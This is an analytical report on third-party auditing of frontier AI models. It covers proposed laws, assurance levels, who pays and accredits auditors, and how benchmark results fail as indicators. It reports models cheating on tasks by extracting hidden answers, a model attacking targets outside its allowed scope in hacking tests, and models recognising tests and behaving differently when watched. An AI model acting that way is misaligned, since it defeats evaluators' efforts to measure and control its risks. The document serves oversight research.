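- Verification organisations would need a state licence, which the state could revoke if they lacked independence or technical skill.
- They would turn the state's standards into test procedures and assess developers continually.
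- They would have sufficient access to the models and give regulators their findings without redactions.
- The state would consider assigning auditors to companies, so that companies no longer hire their own.

Under this plan the state would write the requirements, and the verification organisations would in effect write many of the indicators. That could keep the tests up to date, since a private body can change a procedure faster than a legislature can amend a law. But one organisation could write an easier test than another for the same requirement, and a company free to choose its auditor would have a reason to pick the one with the easier test. The state could prevent this by assigning the auditors or by approving one set of procedures for all of them.

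Under the rule on redactions, California's regulators would see the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report, even if the public didn't.

The report also recommends letting officials shut down a dangerous model immediately, while the courts review the order. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. Most failed audits would fall far short of that standard, so the state would also need smaller penalties, such as fines or a delayed release.

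The recommendations cover only catastrophic risk. CalMatters reports that state law defines this as a single event capable of killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in theft or property damage, through a cyberattack or the actions of an autonomous system. The definition contains numbers, but an auditor can't measure them in a test, so someone would still have to decide which score on a hacking test means a model could cause $1 billion in damage.

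None of this is binding, and legislators could not introduce bills until they returned on 7 December. Xavier Becerra, elected to succeed Newsom, promised to work quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". That list does not include audits, although he may still support them. Anthropic was encouraged that the report advanced the discussion of independent evaluation.

### The White House accord

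The companies that signed the accord on 29 September 2026 agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work. Internal teams are supposed to deal with the risks identified, and an independent committee of the board oversees the findings and the company's response.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree to a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Two companies could then keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

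The choice between an auditor and an evaluator also matters. Suppose a developer uses a filter to block requests for help with cyberattacks. An auditor with a background in security compliance might confirm from the records that the filter was on for every public user all year. An evaluator might send 500 disguised requests and find that 60 get through. Either assessment would seem to fulfil the accord, and the first makes the developer look better. Desai argues that a credible assessment needs both kinds of expertise.

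The accord is voluntary, so a signatory that never hires an auditor breaks no law. OpenAI's November agreements with four research groups are the most concrete step by a signatory, but they may have resulted more from earlier calls for embedded evaluators than from the accord. By early December, neither the government nor the signatories appeared to have published criteria for choosing an auditor or an auditor's report under the accord.

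The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law. Members of both parties support it, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, and in September the Democrat Ted Lieu called for a committee vote on it.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit can range from a review of a company's documents to months of work inside it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers judge how far they can rely on an audit's findings.

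| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly information from the company about a particular system | How that system performs, if the company's information is accurate | The peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and more of the company as a whole | How well the company manages its risks, with less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
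| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | More than at AAL-2, with fewer assumptions, but not that serious deception is impossible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to check the company's account independently | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company claims that no employee can copy a model's weights without a second person's approval. At AAL-1 an auditor might read the policy and accept the company's word that staff follow it. At AAL-2 the auditor might also interview staff and compare the policy with records of who opened the files. At AAL-4 the auditor would have to rule out that the company had falsified the records.

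Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-1 already matched the best existing assessments, so most presumably fell below it. Many relied only on public information and products that anyone could use. METR's later study of Anthropic went further, but it did not assess all the company's risks.

These levels measure something different from the access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed for the European code. An evaluator could have full access to a model's internal workings and still not know who can steal it or how the company uses it before release. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover security, internal use and how a company makes safety decisions, as well as the models.

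A high assurance level also doesn't mean a company is safe, because an AAL-2 audit could find terrible practices. A law would therefore need two minimums, one for the level of assurance and one for what the audit must find. The first could work as a process indicator if someone other than the auditor checked that the audit met the level it claimed.

Audits also go out of date, sometimes within days or weeks, as companies change their models and the software around them. A developer in Illinois could release several models between two annual audits. Brundage and colleagues propose that each report state the conditions under which its findings hold, and that the findings expire once those conditions change. They also propose a new review after a major release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

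### Who pays the auditors

Evaluators usually sign contracts with the companies they examine. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assemblymember who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had admitted to being careful "because we want them to let us back in". Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* also warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

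Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this with bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a common pool that funds the evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. A company could then no longer punish a harsh report by withholding the next fee.

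A pool would not remove all the pressure on auditors. In October, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. METR takes no fees, so the pressure on its staff probably comes from their need for access, which a company could still refuse to an evaluator paid by a pool.

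Having the state assign auditors deals with access more directly, because the company could neither choose a lenient auditor nor drop a strict one. Officials would need to know which organisations have the right skills, and a bad assignment could waste an audit. California's report also proposes a surcharge on the fees companies pay to auditors, to fund CalCompute, a public computing programme. Companies would therefore apparently still pay for their audits, but the fee would give them much less influence if they couldn't switch auditors.

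Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. In the meantime, they would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and to work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for easier terms. People who move between auditors and AI companies, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. This rule would cover recent employees, whom AEF-1's question about current jobs misses.

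### Who accredits them

Someone also has to decide who is qualified to be an auditor. California's report would give this job to the state, and Virginia may create a licence too. Brundage and colleagues propose that the evaluation field set up an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialities. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The nonprofit would write standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

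Some people who argue for accreditation would profit from it. Avani Desai discloses in her article that she is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. If the accord's signatories had to use accredited assessors, Schellman would probably gain customers, while a small research group without accreditation could lose them. Desai also praises a joint product from an accountants' association and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. Two of Brundage's co-authors worked for AIUC, and another worked for UL Solutions, which sells testing and certification.

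These interests are a reason to examine a proposal's details, such as what accreditation costs and whether a biology specialist could get it without also being an expert in corporate controls. They don't refute the case for accreditation, which state officials with no commercial interest in it have also made. Desai herself warns that smaller AI developers must be able to afford the process.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) is more cautious about the whole project. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Matt O'Shaughnessy of CDT told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent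 companies from testing just for show.

Both could be right, depending on what the law requires. A legal minimum will improve a company that would otherwise have done nothing, but a company that was working openly with an evaluator may cut back to the minimum. The New York example suggests that the improvement can be small if the minimum covers too little. But a broad audit is expensive. CDT's guidelines call for expertise in fields from cybersecurity to mental health, and for examining a company's internal incentives as well as its technology.

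Measurable indicators could make the problem worse if an audit covered nothing else. CDT's recommendations on auditing (2025) accept that specific questions can motivate action and help hold companies to account, but warn against pursuing them at the expense of a broader inquiry. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

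CDT's 2025 recommendations would also require auditors to disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined. Compliance would be easy to check, and California could include all three disclosures in the criteria it must publish by May 2027.

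## Whether AI test results can serve as indicators

An aid worker can compare a camp's water supply with the 15-litre minimum because a litre is the same amount everywhere. AI test results are harder to compare with a threshold. The same model can score above or below it depending on how many times testers run the model, what they count as a success and what software they use with it. The test may also contain errors or go out of date within a year, and the model may detect that it is being tested. A standard can reduce these problems by specifying the details of a test and replacing it often, but indicators of how evaluators worked are more reliable than scores.

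### How many clean runs a claim needs

Suppose a standard requires a model to give dangerous help in fewer than 1% of cases, and a developer reports that it saw no failures. If the true rate were exactly 1%, each run would have a 0.99 chance of being clean, and n independent runs would have a 0.99<sup>n</sup> chance of all being clean. To claim a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the developer needs that chance to be at most 5%:

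0.99<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log(0.05) ÷ log(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The developer therefore needs 299 runs without a failure. *R-BED* (2026), a proposal for evaluating whole AI systems, puts the equivalent number at 29 for a 10% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared such figures with the sizes of eight public test sets. Seven were large enough for the 1% claim, but the largest had 2,100 prompts, so none could support a limit of 0.1%. A model that fails on one in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of showing no failures on a set of 520.

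The rule can also reject good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. A standard could instead allow one failure in 473 runs, which supports the same claim. Some formulas require many more runs. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems with Hoeffding's inequality, which would require about 15,000 runs without a failure to support a limit of 1%. The paper accepts that some sufficiently safe models would fail.

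These calculations assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use. If a tester runs ten prompts 30 times each, the 300 results may provide little more information than the first ten. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, each attempted 30 times. Neither count can be used directly in the formula, and readers cannot calculate a limit on the true rate from a 0% result published without the number of runs.

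The wording of a task can change a model's failure rate as much as switching to a new model would. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). Even the lower result would not show that Astra meets a limit of 1%, because two failures in 500 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.25%.

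Attackers are a further problem because they choose prompts deliberately and can keep trying. At a failure rate of 1%, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### What counts as a success

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer.

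| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Too long for its tasks to measure reliably |

Suppose a standard required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 48 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would not need them under METR's usual rule but would under either of the others. It is reasonable to count an attempt as a failure when the model steals the answer, because the model hasn't shown that it can do the task. It is also reasonable to object that the model has shown a skill that may be dangerous, and that counting the attempt as a failure makes it look less capable.

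METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model probably couldn't automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Evaluators who weigh several kinds of evidence can still reach a conclusion when one measurement fails, which they couldn't do if they had to follow a rule tied to that measurement.

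### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports the model's scores with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, well above its best Standard score.

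*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a similar effect in an older model. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI changed how the harness handled the model's memory. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but it uses the same settings in its own products.

Readers can easily miss a difference in harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own earlier coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's comparable score was 62.7%.

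ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, because a shared harness is better for comparing companies, while a harness built for the model gives a result closer to what the model can do in practice. According to UK AISI, the international network of government institutes also agrees that evaluators should test for best-case performance or expected use depending on their purpose. For a danger threshold, the higher score is usually more relevant, since an attacker can also build a better harness.

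### Faulty questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, which a model solves by writing code that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, one hidden test required a function name that did not appear in the problem.

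That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the set. A model that solved everything else and none of these would score about 84%, so a threshold of 90% would mostly reward models that had seen the answers. Some models had seen them, and every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce at least some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

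Scores on the replacement benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation to use it. Automated reviewers under human supervision had found 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers had found 249. If the 30% estimate is right, a model could score at most 70% by solving only sound tasks, so a score of 80.3% must include passes on broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete work.

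OpenAI competes on these tests, so an outside check is useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, judged 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

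Errors of this kind can distort a safety decision, because an impossible question makes a model look less capable than it is and a leaked answer makes it look more capable. For example, noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's score in hacking tests fell from 100% to 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical security flaws.

### How fast a threshold goes out of date

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of mathematics problems that can take a specialist days to solve. When the research group Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later scored 13%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

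Part of the rise may come from corrections to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a revision in June 2026 corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. Even if all 19 of these problems had been impossible to solve, a perfect model could have scored 62% on the old version, so most of the increase from 5% must have another cause.

A threshold of 50% would have seemed hard to reach in the summer of 2025, but a little over a year later it would have been useless because the best models would all have passed it. Sphere, by contrast, could wait seven years between its last two full editions. Safety tests also go out of date. OpenAI retired two tests of whether outsiders' hidden instructions can hijack its models because recent models had reached the top of the scale.

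### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas the amount of water in a tank stays the same when someone measures it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from recognizing almost no tests to near the American level within months.

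Being able to recognise a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of six models that provides the newest figures on unprompted mentions. In a test of whether they respected warnings, the models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of runs, depending on the model, against 4.6% to 23.5% in comparable real use.

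The models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in real use. Their interpretation of the test's purpose seems to have affected the results. They succeeded in 61.3% of the runs in which they identified the purpose correctly, and in 22.8% of those in which they inferred the opposite purpose. The study only roughly matched tests with real use, but it suggests that recognizing a test can make a model look worse as well as better, so an evaluator can't correct for recognition just by subtracting a few points from a good result.

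Other evidence is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that telling Anthropic's Fable 5.2 it was in a test cut its cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same statement lowered its predecessor's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls this work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested.

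Evaluators already treat a model's recognition of a test as a reason to distrust the result. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's account of Apollo Research's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no extreme misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a recognition score next to every safety result. The score would be a good process indicator, although nobody yet knows what score should disqualify a test.

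### Fixing the test, revising it or leaving the score free

A standard can specify the whole test protocol along with the threshold. Epoch AI's published protocol for FrontierMath, for example, includes the full prompt, a limit of one million tokens per problem and a 30-second limit for each piece of code. A safety threshold could then be "at most one failure in 473 runs" on a named version of a test, with a named harness and a rule for handling cheating. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) states its claims with similar precision. It set a 20% tolerance in advance for an automated evaluator's false-alarm rate, found no false alarms in 20 cases, and calculated an upper limit of 13.9% for the rate, which it claims only for cases sampled in the same way.

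Fixing the protocol makes results comparable, but it can also keep a bad protocol in use. If a law had named the original ARC-AGI-3 harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's official score on the public games would have stayed at 13.3% even after developers found a better way to run the model. Developers could also train their models for a test they know in advance.

Frequent revision deals with some of this. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a newer test of 68 mathematical problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. Every model gets the same problems and a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. The new test can again distinguish between strong models, but a threshold set on the old test doesn't apply to it. Whoever revises a standard would have to run the same models on both versions and set the threshold again. That takes money and staff every year, and the organizations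 that maintain the aid standards struggle to find these even for much less frequent revisions.

The remaining option is to set a standard for the evaluation process instead of the score. NPR reports a case in which an outsider could check such an indicator, the time given to evaluators, without settling any dispute about harnesses. AEF-1 states that independent evaluators often need at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five for Astra, and SecureBio disclosed that it got four and had reduced the scope of its work.

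Requiring evaluators to record how they ran a test is the most workable standard for now, but it leaves open the hardest question, which is whether the model is safe enough to release. Experts can interpret a result differently even when the evaluator has recorded every setting, so someone still has to make that decision. Fixed limits on test results make most sense for narrow claims, such as how often a filter misses requests from a defined set of attacks.

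### Which indicators hold up

The table sorts indicators from the documents in the earlier cases, along with some that their requirements suggest.

| Indicator | Does it hold up? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, settings and number of runs are on record | Yes | A checker can mark each item present or absent. |
| Business days for outside testing | Yes | Anyone with the dates gets the same number. |
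| Five random samples from each test, in the European code | Yes | The AI Office can count them and ask for more. |
| No more than 30 business days' delay before evaluators publish | Yes, apart from exceptional cases | Two dates settle it. |
| No overlap between training and test data | Partly | A program finds exact copies, but near-copies need judgement, and buyers rarely see the training data. |
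| A confidence interval for each score | Partly | Its presence is easy to check, but its calculation isn't. |
| A new model scores no higher than a reference model | Partly | Using the same set-up for both helps, but not if both are near the maximum. |
| A safeguard fails in fewer than 1% of attacks | Only for the attacks tested | Attackers may find others. |
| A score above which a model counts as dangerous | Not by itself | It depends on the scoring rule, the harness and the age of the test. |

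The only AI test results that clearly work as indicators are process indicators. A water standard made up only of process indicators would confirm that someone had measured the supply but would set no minimum number of litres. Of the results that only partly work, the comparison with a reference model is probably the best, because many errors in a test affect both models. The comparison fails if only the newer model recognises the test or has seen the answers.

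### Whether a minimum becomes a target

Once a score has consequences, companies have a reason to raise it by whatever means is easiest. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, increasingly reflected models' exposure to the test. Models could have learned the answers without anyone trying to cheat, though, because the problems came from public software projects that many companies use as training data.

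FrontierMath offers a better check because OpenAI, which funded it, had access to only some of the problems. On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, according to Epoch AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but training on the visible problems would have produced the opposite pattern. Private questions therefore make this kind of gaming detectable and remove much of its benefit.

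A model can also do perfectly on one safety test and badly on a related one. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the targets it is allowed to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a failure rate of 0% for Astra, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in the British institute's simulated hacking challenges, Astra went out of bounds in 12% of runs under the original instructions. A standard requiring 0% on OpenAI's test would therefore have missed the behaviour the institute found. The tests differ in many ways, so the different results don't show that OpenAI trained the model to pass its own test.

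Process indicators can become targets too. A company could give evaluators exactly 20 business days but withhold the documents they need, or report 299 clean runs on easy prompts. This does less damage than targeting test results, because evaluators who get 20 days still have more time, whereas a model trained on leaked answers may be no safer. Companies that exceed a minimum might also cut back to it, but that risk seems minor while evaluators get four days for a model as capable as Astra.
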